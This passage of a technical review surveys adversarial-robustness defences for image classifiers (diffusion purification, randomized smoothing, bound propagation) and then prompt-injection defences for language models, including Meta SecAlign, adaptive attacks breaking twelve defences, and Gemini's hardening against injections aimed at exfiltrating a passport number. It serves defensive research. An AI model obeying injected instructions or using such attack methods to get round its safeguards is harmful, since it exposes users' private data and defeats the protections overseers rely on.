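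Kassis and colleagues then designed an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, which the added noise doesn't easily drown out. Even with voting, accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to 0% for three ImageNet classifiers. This attack had no l-infinity budget and could make any change that kept a measure of visual difference below a threshold, so these results aren't directly comparable with the others. They still undermine the claim that DiffPure copes well with unfamiliar attacks.

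### Taking away the randomness

DiffPure lost more than half of its robust accuracy when the attacker knew which random numbers it would use. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested this by using the same random numbers in the attack and in the test. Robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. They cite a separate group that used the same approach on CIFAR-10 and got 16.8%.

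Averaging gradients over random runs can't fully close this gap, because the average points towards a change that works fairly well against most random draws, while the best attack depends heavily on the particular draw. Liu and Wei found a correlation of only 0.08 between attacks designed for two different draws, and 0.17 between an averaged attack and one designed for the draw in use.

The original paper contained a hint of this. Nie and colleagues also tested a version that adds no fresh noise while denoising, and its robust accuracy was 39.86%, compared with 70.64% for the standard version.

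The estimates for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 differ mainly in how the attacker gets gradients and what counts as a success. The classifiers also differ somewhat:

| Evaluation | Gradients | Attack succeeds if | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | adjoint | one run fails | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | direct, through fewer steps | one run fails | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | most of ten runs fail | 39.45% |
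| Kassis and colleagues | exact | any of 20 runs on the finished image fails | 30.86% |
| Liu and Wei | through the purifier, random numbers known | the run with those numbers fails | 23.7% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | any of ten runs at any attack step fails | 17.19% |

Carlini and colleagues let defenders keep fresh random numbers secret, so the 23.7% assumes a stronger attacker than usual. If the attacker gets only one try, the fairest estimate is probably about 45% to 50%. That is better than an undefended network, which AutoAttack reduces to 0% accuracy, but far below the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Their network also has higher clean accuracy and needs no purification step.

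### Nine defences that adapt at test time

Lee and Kim found that purifying an image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier reduced robustness. Nie and colleagues had reported an improvement, but Lee and Kim attacked with better gradients. A TRADES network kept 55.32% accuracy under attack without purification, 54.02% with t* = 0.1 and 51.52% with t* = 0.2. A stronger network's accuracy fell from 69.03% to 58.24% and then 52.97% at the same settings. The classifier had learned to handle attacked images, and purification probably gave it unfamiliar ones while adding a component that could itself be attacked.

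This has happened with other defences too. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined nine defences that run extra computation on each input, either to purify it or to adjust the network. They compared each with the fixed network beneath it. The budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, except for Chen and colleagues' defence (2/255):

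| Defence by | Reported accuracy | Re-evaluated | Fixed network alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Wu and colleagues | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Hwang and colleagues | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Qian and colleagues | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
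| Yoon and colleagues | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Shi and colleagues | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Chen and colleagues | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |

The first four made the network less robust. Kang and colleagues' defence adds a layer that is supposed to settle into a stable state even if an attacker disturbs its input. They ran AutoAttack on the fixed network and tested the defended one on the resulting images. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, and it failed on most images because the fixed network was already fairly robust, so most of the test images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues used an attack that always returns an altered image, and accuracy on 1,000 images fell from 60.9% to 52.2%.

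Yoon and colleagues' defence is the exception. It purifies images with a close relative of a diffusion model and raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 33.7%. Lee and Kim later measured 33.48% for the same defence, so the gain looks reliable, though it is less than half of what the original paper reported.

### Evidence for a real benefit

The best argument that purification does more than hide gradients comes from defences without any randomness. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, purified ImageNet images by compressing and reconstructing them. Some compression programs produce blurry reconstructions, while others fill in realistic detail, such as plausible leaves on a tree. With a ResNet-50 classifier, accuracy under the best of several adaptive attacks was as follows:

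| Compression model | 4/255, less realistic | 4/255, more realistic | 8/255, less realistic | 8/255, more realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior / HiFiC | 0.98% | 11.83% | 0.02% | 6.65% |
| MRIC | 26.68% | 39.00% | 12.20% | 21.10% |
| CRDR | 16.30% | 34.50% | 8.60% | 21.18% |

More realistic reconstructions were harder to attack in every case. To check for masked gradients, Räber and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the compression and computed gradients through that network. The realistic versions were still more robust, so Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking doesn't explain the difference. The 39.00% is about the same as the 39.11% that Lee and Kim measured for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at the same budget.

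I would not put too much weight on that match.

Unless stated otherwise, the attacks ran for only ten PGD steps, and MRIC was tested against only one type of attack, so stronger tests could lower its figure.

Liu and Wei offer an explanation for why DiffPure keeps some of its robustness when the attacker knows the random numbers. On CIFAR-10, they found that purification moved attacked images further from the clean originals, increasing the average l2 distance from about 1.1 to 3.6. But with the random numbers fixed, it moves slightly different versions of an image to nearly the same place, shrinking the region they occupy to about a quarter of its original radius. This also shrinks the attacker's change, making it less likely to cross a decision boundary. Purifiers that shrank the region more were also more robust.

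### Purifiers since DiffPure

Newer purifiers often have much higher reported robustness, but the same problems with gradients recur. MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Its original evaluation measured 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker has to take the gradient of a gradient, which common software omits by default. Kassis and colleagues included it and measured 25.78% robust accuracy with a majority vote over 128 runs, and 2.73% when any one mistake counted as a failure.

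*TARO* (2026) proposes a purifier that optimises each image. It warns about the same default setting and runs its attacks through the whole optimisation. *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes randomness from its purifier and gives the attacker the random number generator, which avoids one source of inflated results. However, its adaptive attack uses BPDA's approximate gradients, which overestimated DiffPure's robustness by more than 30 points.

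Even attacks that use exact gradients can overstate a purifier's robustness. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on web pages that AI agents read as images, with exact gradients through every denoising step. Running the attack for longer on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, so the shorter attack had missed some successes. On ten pages, with a perturbation budget of 128/255, accuracy fell to 30% and 35%. A budget that large lets the attacker turn the whole page grey, so even this attack missed the worst case unless guessing would score as well.

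Keeping the purifier secret may not help much. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, designed attacks against one diffusion purifier and tried them, unchanged, on others that used filtering, compression or diffusion. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. Every purifier protected the same classifier, and the attacker had access to it, which an outsider might not. If the classifier is public, though, many attacks would probably still get through when a defender keeps the purifier secret or switches between several at random.

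## Diffusion denoised smoothing, which gives a provable guarantee

Most robustness figures for adversarial training, detectors and purifiers are measured by running attacks, so a better attack can lower them, as happened to DiffPure several times. Randomized smoothing gives a provable figure that no attack can lower. Like DiffPure, it adds random noise to the image, but it classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common label. A larger majority for that label guarantees that it will stay the same under larger changes to the image.

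### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier f, the "base classifier", and build a smoothed classifier g from it:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + ε) = c )

Here ε is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every pixel value. Suppose the winning class has a probability p of more than one half. Then g gives the same answer for every image whose l2 distance from x is less than

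R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In a normal distribution, a share p of values lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the average. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so if σ is 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies get the label "cat", the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. A 99% majority would give a radius of about 1.16, and a 60% majority only about 0.13.

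A certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same within a certain radius, but that answer may be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The certificate is still useful when a deployed system receives an altered image, because the original would have received the same label if the alteration was smaller than the certified radius around the altered image.

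### Why no attack can beat the certificate

When an attacker changes the image by δ, all the noisy copies shift by δ. If δ is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds of copies largely overlap, so the vote can't change much.

To find out how much it can change, Cohen and colleagues asked which base classifier would lose the most votes. The worst case turns out to be a linear classifier whose decision boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the attacker's change. Only the noise in that one direction then matters. In the example, 90% of the copies lie on the "cat" side, so the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 0.64. The attacker moves the image straight towards it:

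| Size of the change | Distance left to the boundary | Smallest possible vote for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 61% |
| 0.64 | 0 | 50% |

Any other base classifier that starts with 90% of the votes for "cat" keeps at least this many, so "cat" wins at every distance below 0.64. In general, the smallest possible vote share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half while ‖δ‖ is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

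The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier except its share of the vote. It therefore covers adaptive attackers who know every weight, compute perfect gradients and try as often as they like. Masked gradients don't affect the certificate, because it doesn't depend on an attack having failed. The noise must be fresh, because an attacker who knew the random numbers in advance could target the particular noisy copies used in the vote.

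### From retraining to an off-the-shelf denoiser

The certificate is only useful if the base classifier classifies noisy images correctly, and ordinary classifiers don't. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applied smoothing to an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell to 12%, and certified accuracy was 4% at a radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues had avoided this by training the base classifier on noisy images, which gave 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at the same radius. But their method requires retraining the model for each noise level.

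Salman and colleagues instead trained a denoiser and put it in front of the unmodified classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form a base classifier. The denoiser only needs to remove the random noise that the defender added, not the attacker's change. Certified accuracy rose from 4% to 33%, or to 31% without access to the classifier's internals. They also applied the method to the commercial image-recognition services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose models they could only query.

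Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, removed the remaining training by using a public diffusion model as the denoiser. Their method, diffusion denoised smoothing, processes each copy as follows:

1. It adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. It finds the diffusion step t at which the model expects this much noise and multiplies the noisy image by √α, where α is the share of the image's variance left at that step.
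3. It runs the diffusion model once and takes its best guess at the clean image.
4. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

Smoothing only adds noise, while a diffusion model also shrinks the image, so the two have to be matched. At step t, the diffusion model expects √α · x plus noise of standard deviation √(1 − α). Dividing both by √α shows that the right step is the one where

σ² = (1 − α) / α

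For example, noise of 0.25 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.5 on the diffusion model's scale from −1 to 1. Squaring 0.5 gives 0.25 = (1 − α)/α, so α = 0.8. This noise level is about 1.5 times what DiffPure adds to CIFAR-10 images at its standard setting.

Running the diffusion model once is faster and more accurate than running it step by step. The usual step-by-step process adds fresh noise each time and invents missing detail, so the picture may look sharper but show the wrong thing. A single step gives a blurry image that is mostly faithful to the original. Carlini and colleagues later found that a multi-step method without fresh noise does slightly better than a single step, but needs 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy.

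Training the diffusion model on a broad range of noise also seems to help. At a noise level of σ = 0.5, a classifier recognised 72.3% of the CIFAR-10 images cleaned by a model trained on the full range of noise, compared with 60.1% of those cleaned by a model trained only at that level.

### Accuracy before and after smoothing

On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a classifier with 88.6% accuracy and made 10,000 noisy copies of each of 1,000 test images. The columns after clean accuracy give certified accuracy at each l2 radius:

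| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the classifier started at 97.9%, and they made 100,000 copies of each image:

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
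| 0.25 | 88.1% | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.0% | 65.8% | 53.4% | 41.8% | 32.1% |

At the lowest noise level, smoothing lowers clean accuracy by 5.8 points on ImageNet and 9.8 on CIFAR-10. The 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet was 14 points above the best earlier result at that radius, partly because the classifier had seen more data. With a WideResNet-28-10 trained only on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 83.8%, and certified accuracy at 0.5 was 55.7%. With the same network design and l2 budget, DiffPure had 91.03% clean accuracy and 78.58% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy is an upper bound from an attack that later proved weak, whereas the 55.7% is a lower bound.

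The clean accuracy figures are lower partly because the counting is strict. An image counts as wrong unless its correct class demonstrably gets more than half the votes, even if that class wins easily with 45%. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, tested Carlini and colleagues' method on 250 ImageNet images at σ = 1.0. It scored 62.0% by the strict count and 69.6% when the correct class only needed the most votes.

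The defence needs no attack samples. Even the noise level σ can be chosen with ordinary labelled images, by computing certified accuracy on them and picking the σ that does best at the radius of interest. The defence doesn't change the classifier and uses only its predicted labels, so it also works for rented models, though the customer pays for every noisy copy classified. It also needs a diffusion model suited to the kind of image being classified.

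### How much the guarantee covers

An l2 radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one value by the full brightness range, 100 values by 25 of the 255 brightness steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. An ImageNet image of the usual size has about 150,000 values, so the same budget spread evenly over all of them allows less than one brightness step each. The common l-infinity budget of 4/255 allows an l2 change of up to about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the ImageNet table.

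The situation for CIFAR-10 is similar. Its usual l-infinity budget of 8/255 permits an l2 change of up to 1.74, so a certificate needs an l2 radius of at least 1.74 to cover it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) re-tested Carlini and colleagues' method with 10,000 copies per image. With σ = 1.0, the method certified 7.32% of the images at a radius of 1.75. Most of the others may well be robust too, but smoothing can't prove it.

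More noise gives larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, because a shape that covers many pixels remains visible when each pixel is noisy. Even on ImageNet's high-resolution photographs, though, σ = 1.0 reduced clean accuracy by 28.6 points.

The guarantee is limited to l2 distance because of the noise. Without further knowledge of the base classifier, the region certified by Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions is exactly an l2 ball. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to other shapes, including regions that allow larger changes in some directions than in others. None of these guarantees covers an attacker who rotates the picture or puts a sticker on a road sign, unless the resulting change in pixel values is tiny.

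### Sampling and abstention

Nobody can compute the exact vote over all possible noise, so the defender estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability. The resulting certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the defender can't rule out that a few in ten thousand other noisy copies would disagree, so the largest possible radius is about 3.2σ, or about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies. This explains the zeros in the tables, such as the one for ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and a radius of 1.0, where the limit with 10,000 copies is 0.8.

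*LipNeXt* (2026) proposes networks with a deterministic guarantee instead of smoothing. It argues that even a 0.1% error rate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that lowering the rate would take far more copies. The second claim seems overstated. If all copies agree, reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many copies for the same radius. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy barely depended on the error rate they chose.

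Computing time is a more serious problem. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, without a denoiser. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet system takes 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. Processing 10,000 copies of an image at that rate would take more than four hours, or about eight minutes if 1.5 seconds is the time for a whole batch.

A deployed system can certify only test images, to estimate its certified accuracy once, and use far fewer copies for everyday predictions. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies per prediction, which took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet and gave 65% accuracy. Carlini and colleagues' smaller CIFAR-10 system handles 825 copies a second, so 100 copies take about 0.12 seconds and 100,000 take about two minutes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on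 a locally linear approximation of the network and reports certification almost ten times as fast.

With few copies, the vote is sometimes too close to call, so the system abstains. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can make abstentions much more common. In the earlier example, a change of 0.63 is within the certified radius of 0.64, but it can reduce the vote for "cat" to 51%, which a small sample can't distinguish from a tie. The system still won't give a wrong answer, except with the small probability allowed by the test, but it may abstain. This could be acceptable for a content filter that sends unclear cases to a person, but for a car's camera an abstention is hardly better than an error.

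The defender can prevent it by certifying a smaller radius. If "cat" must keep at least 60% of the vote, which 1,000 copies are almost always enough to confirm, the radius in the example shrinks from 0.64 to 0.51.

### Attempts to improve it

Most of the 2025 work is about reducing the damage done by the noise. The diffusion model never estimates the noise perfectly, and its errors remain in the cleaned image, which then looks unlike the classifier's training data. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) therefore search for noise that leads to especially misleading images after denoising, and fine-tune the classifier on those images.

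On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 62% to 74% and clean accuracy from 73% to 79%. Fine-tuning on ordinary random noise had already raised them to 68% and 76%. The test used only 100 images, so chance could shift each figure by about nine points. Unlike the original, this method also requires the defender to modify the classifier and generate samples that closely resemble attacks.

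Sun and colleagues let the noise level depend on the image. A second smoothed network first chooses σ, and the defender certifies that this choice stays the same throughout the radius. Otherwise an attacker could change the noise level along with the image. On ImageNet, their version with a fine-tuned classifier compares with fixed noise and an unmodified classifier as follows:

| Noise | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
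|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for every image | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 for every image | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The new version performs reasonably well across the whole range, and it beats an earlier adaptive method at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. But at every radius in the table, one of the two fixed noise levels does better. On CIFAR-10, choosing the noise also increased the time per certificate from 14.07 to 22.58 seconds. A defender who knows which radius matters would probably do better with a single noise level.

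Shpilevskiy and colleagues guide the diffusion model towards the original image over many steps and account for the information each step uses. Certified accuracy at radius zero (the strict count of correct answers) rose from 38.4% to 46.8% at σ = 1.5 with five denoised versions of each noisy copy. At σ = 1.0 it fell from 62.0% to 60.4%. They write that smoothing can still certify only small attacks and lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and the other 2025 results support this.

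### Tasks other than classification

A classifier only has to get the general subject of a picture right, so it can tolerate some blur. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, tested the same kind of denoising on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model that other programs build on. The results for the largest of the three versions they tested, on unattacked images, were:

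| Task and measure | No denoising | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 97.51% | 98.03% | 83.49% |
| Segmentation, overlap with the correct outlines | 76.94% | 77.04% | 63.24% |
| Image retrieval, average precision | 88.91% | 88.61% | 66.5% |
| Depth estimation, error (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

High noise increased the depth error by 57%. In one picture, the denoiser removed a boat completely, and the segmentation map came out empty.

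Low noise did no harm but gave little protection. With an l-infinity budget of 3/255, an attack that ignored the denoiser still cut classification accuracy to 2.2%, and attacks that included low-noise denoising in their gradients also weakened the defence. High noise withstood every attack tested. These tests used one denoised copy per image and no vote, so they give no certificates, and voting might recover some of the lost accuracy. But the accuracy loss is likely to be larger for tasks that depend on fine detail than the classification results suggest.

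### Certified training by bound propagation

The main alternative to smoothing builds the guarantee into the network's weights. Interval bound propagation follows a whole range of inputs through the network, instead of a single image. Each pixel value starts as an interval with a centre μ and a half-width r, such as 8/255. A layer with weights W and offsets b turns these into

new centre = Wμ + b, new half-width = |W| r

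where |W| contains the weights without their minus signs. For a linear classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.01, the score's half-width is 0.96. A cat image with a score of +0.5 therefore has possible scores from −0.46 to 1.46, and there is no certificate. If the correct class still beats every other class at the worst ends of the final intervals, no attack within the budget can succeed. In deep networks, the intervals quickly become much wider than the real range of outputs, because the method treats values as independent when they aren't. Certified training therefore adjusts the weights to keep the intervals narrow, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) puts interval bound propagation at the core of all recent leading methods of this kind.

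Bound propagation gives a guarantee that covers l-infinity changes directly, without sampling or abstention, but the defender has to retrain the model and loses far more clean accuracy. RobustBench lists one such CIFAR-10 network at 44.73% clean accuracy, about half that of smoothing at σ = 0.25. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation* (2018) reported a verified error of 67.96% at 8/255, so about 32% of images were correct and certified. Smoothing reached only 7.32% at roughly the l2 radius needed to cover that budget, and its clean accuracy at that noise level was 47.98%. Smoothing is clearly the better choice for small l2 changes, but bound propagation, though older, gives a stronger guarantee at the usual l-infinity budget.

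## Meta SecAlign, a language model trained on sample attacks

Developers can train a language model on attacks, much as they train an image classifier on altered images. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of openly released models trained this way to resist prompt injection, where an attacker hides an instruction in something the model reads. The models stop nearly all ready-made injections but very few adaptive ones. Later work has partly explained and partly fixed this failure.

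### How the training works

A language model receives the user's request and the material to work on as one long text, so it can easily mistake part of the material for a request. Meta SecAlign adds a separate message type for untrusted material. The surrounding software must identify which sources are untrusted and put their content, such as web pages, emails and tool results, in messages of this type. Training teaches the model to use these messages as information without obeying any instructions in them.

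The training examples come from a public collection of everyday requests, not from real attacks. A program builds each one as follows:

1. It takes a request and its accompanying data, such as a request for a recipe with "omelette" as the dish.
2. It picks another request at random, such as a question about the origins of yoga, and inserts it into the data. This is the simulated injection.
3. It has the undefended model answer the original request without the injection. The omelette recipe becomes the wanted answer.
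4. It has the undefended model answer the inserted request alone. The text about yoga becomes the unwanted answer.

The collection yields about 19,000 examples. A method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the weights so that the model favours the wanted answers. For each example, it minimises

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ) − log( π(u|x) / π₀(u|x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt with the injection, w the wanted answer and u the unwanted one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, π₀ is the same probability for the original model, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how much a change in probability counts.

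At the start, the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the recipe twice as likely and the yoga answer a thousand times less likely. With β = 0.1, the number inside σ is 0.1 × (0.69 + 6.91) = 0.76, and the loss falls to 0.38. Measuring both changes against the original model is meant to keep the new model close to the original, so that it doesn't lose other abilities.

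An earlier version, SecAlign, always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, which is often the user's own. This harmed agents most, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as an email program. Meta SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning instead. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks for agents, this raised the share of completed tasks from 15.5% to 84.5%. The share was again 15.5% when the example answers came from an old OpenAI model instead of the model itself.

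### Usefulness and fixed tests

Chen and colleagues trained several models this way. These are some of the results for a Llama model with 70 billion weights:

| Test | Undefended | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), correct | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond), correct | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| Web navigation (WASP), tasks completed | 62.2% | 59.5% |
| Agent tasks (AgentDojo), tasks completed | 59.8% | 84.5% |
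| Injections in text tasks (SEP), attack success | 99.7% | 4.0% |
| Injections in tool results (InjecAgent), attack success | 53.8% | 0.5% |
| Injections in agent tasks (AgentDojo), attack success | 14.7% | 1.9% |

The model lost at most 2.7 points on any of eight usefulness tests. The big gain on AgentDojo is specific to this model, which before training often got stuck in loops or failed to produce a usable tool call. Three other models lost one to two points on the same tasks. The defence adds no computation after training.

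All of these attacks were fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues also tried an attack that uses the model's gradients, which succeeded 47.1% of the time against Meta SecAlign and 98.1% of the time against the undefended model. They acknowledge that Meta SecAlign remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign and eleven other defences. They used four kinds of attacker: a gradient-based program, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack, an automated search, and over 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work and set only loose limits on computing power. They also checked the successful attacks by hand.

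The table gives the highest success rate of the automated attacks:

| Group | Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | marks off parts of the prompt to separate the request from the data | over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching | repeats the request after the data | over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | adds an optimised text that discourages harmful answers | 98% |
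| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | trains the model to separate requests from data | every case tested |
| Training on attacks | Meta SecAlign | trains on pairs of wanted and unwanted answers | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | flag suspicious text | over 90% each |
| Filters | PIGuard | flags suspicious text | 71% |
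| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | checks whether the data distract a model from a secret task | every case tested |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | runs the model again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 95% |

Meta SecAlign's 96% attack success rate was measured on AgentDojo, where the reported rate for fixed attacks had been 2%. The result for Circuit Breakers comes from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because the tests and attacks differed.

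An attacker who knew nothing about the MELON defence succeeded 76% of the time, and one who knew it completely succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping the design secret therefore gave some protection, but far too little to rely on.

The human participants found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON. They broke every scenario in a selected group, while the automated search broke 69% and so missed weaknesses in almost a third. A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, so the 100% doesn't measure how well a typical attacker would do.

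The lowest attack success rate was 71%, against the filter PIGuard, but filters raised more false alarms than the other defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

### Why fixed training attacks may not be enough

Nasr and colleagues explain the failure of the trained models by comparing them with image classifiers. Adversarial training with the min-max objective keeps generating new attacks, whereas Meta SecAlign learns from injections that a program prepared beforehand. A model can learn to resist those injections without learning to resist more sophisticated ones.

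The explanation is plausible, but the twelve results don't establish it, because they include no language model trained on continually updated attacks to compare with Meta SecAlign. Data Sentinel did train its detector with a min-max objective, and the attacks still got past it every time, so optimising attacks during training is evidently not sufficient, at least for a detector.

Google's work on Gemini is a partial test, because it used much stronger training attacks. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They used automated attacks to collect many thousands of successful injections, then generated answers that ignored the injections and carried out the user's request. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these and also trained it with reinforcement learning.

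On 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate was 92% for Gemini 2.0 and 18% for Gemini 2.5. Google then ran the automated attacks directly against Gemini 2.5. The attacker's goal was to make the model send out a passport number from the user's conversation. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool:

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
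|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. But an attacker can choose the best method, and TAP still succeeded more than half the time with email and nearly always with the calendar. Google had also used these same types of attack to make the training data, so an unfamiliar one might do even better.

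Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of capability. They cite Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between answers. The score matched those of other top models, which rules out a disastrous loss but not a small one, since the same model might have scored higher without the adversarial training. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than 2.0, and Shi and colleagues think this reduced the improvement against TAP and Actor-Critic, because they found that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

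In the calendar test, a simple warning in the prompt not to reveal private information cut TAP's success rate to 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against the fine-tuned Gemini 2.5. However, the warning could get in the way when users want an agent to share their private information, for example with an airline. Shi and colleagues also suspect that it works better in their simple tests than it would against more complicated attacks. They recommend combining training with outside protections such as CaMeL, which limits what an injected instruction can do.

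### Training on stronger attacks

Chen, Peng and colleagues, a team that included some of Meta SecAlign's inventors, reported a more direct test in *SecPO* (October 2026). They kept Meta SecAlign's basic design but searched for new injections throughout training. For each example, an automated search made 240 attempts against the model's current weights and kept the most effective injection. Training a Llama model with 8 billion weights took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 chips.

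They also changed the loss. In Meta SecAlign, π₀ is the original model's probability for an answer when it sees the injected prompt. But the original model tends to obey the injection, so staying close to it means staying insecure. SecPO instead uses the original model's probabilities for the clean prompt:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(w|x) / π₀(w|clean) ) − log( π(u|x) / π₀(u|clean) ) ] )

Suppose the injection multiplies the original model's odds of giving the unwanted answer, rather than the wanted one, by e⁵⁰. Such large factors are possible because whole answers have tiny probabilities. When training has just undone this shift, the old loss pushes the model at only 0.7% of full strength, because by its measure the problem is nearly solved. The new loss still pushes at 50%, so it gives more weight to examples in which the injection had a large effect.

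To separate the two changes, Chen, Peng and colleagues added them one at a time. The Llama model trained on fresh attacks. A larger model, Qwen with 27 billion weights, trained on a saved copy of the attacks found for Llama:

| Model and test attack | Meta SecAlign | With stronger attacks | With stronger attacks and new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, genetic search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
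| Llama 8B, TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 27B, genetic search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
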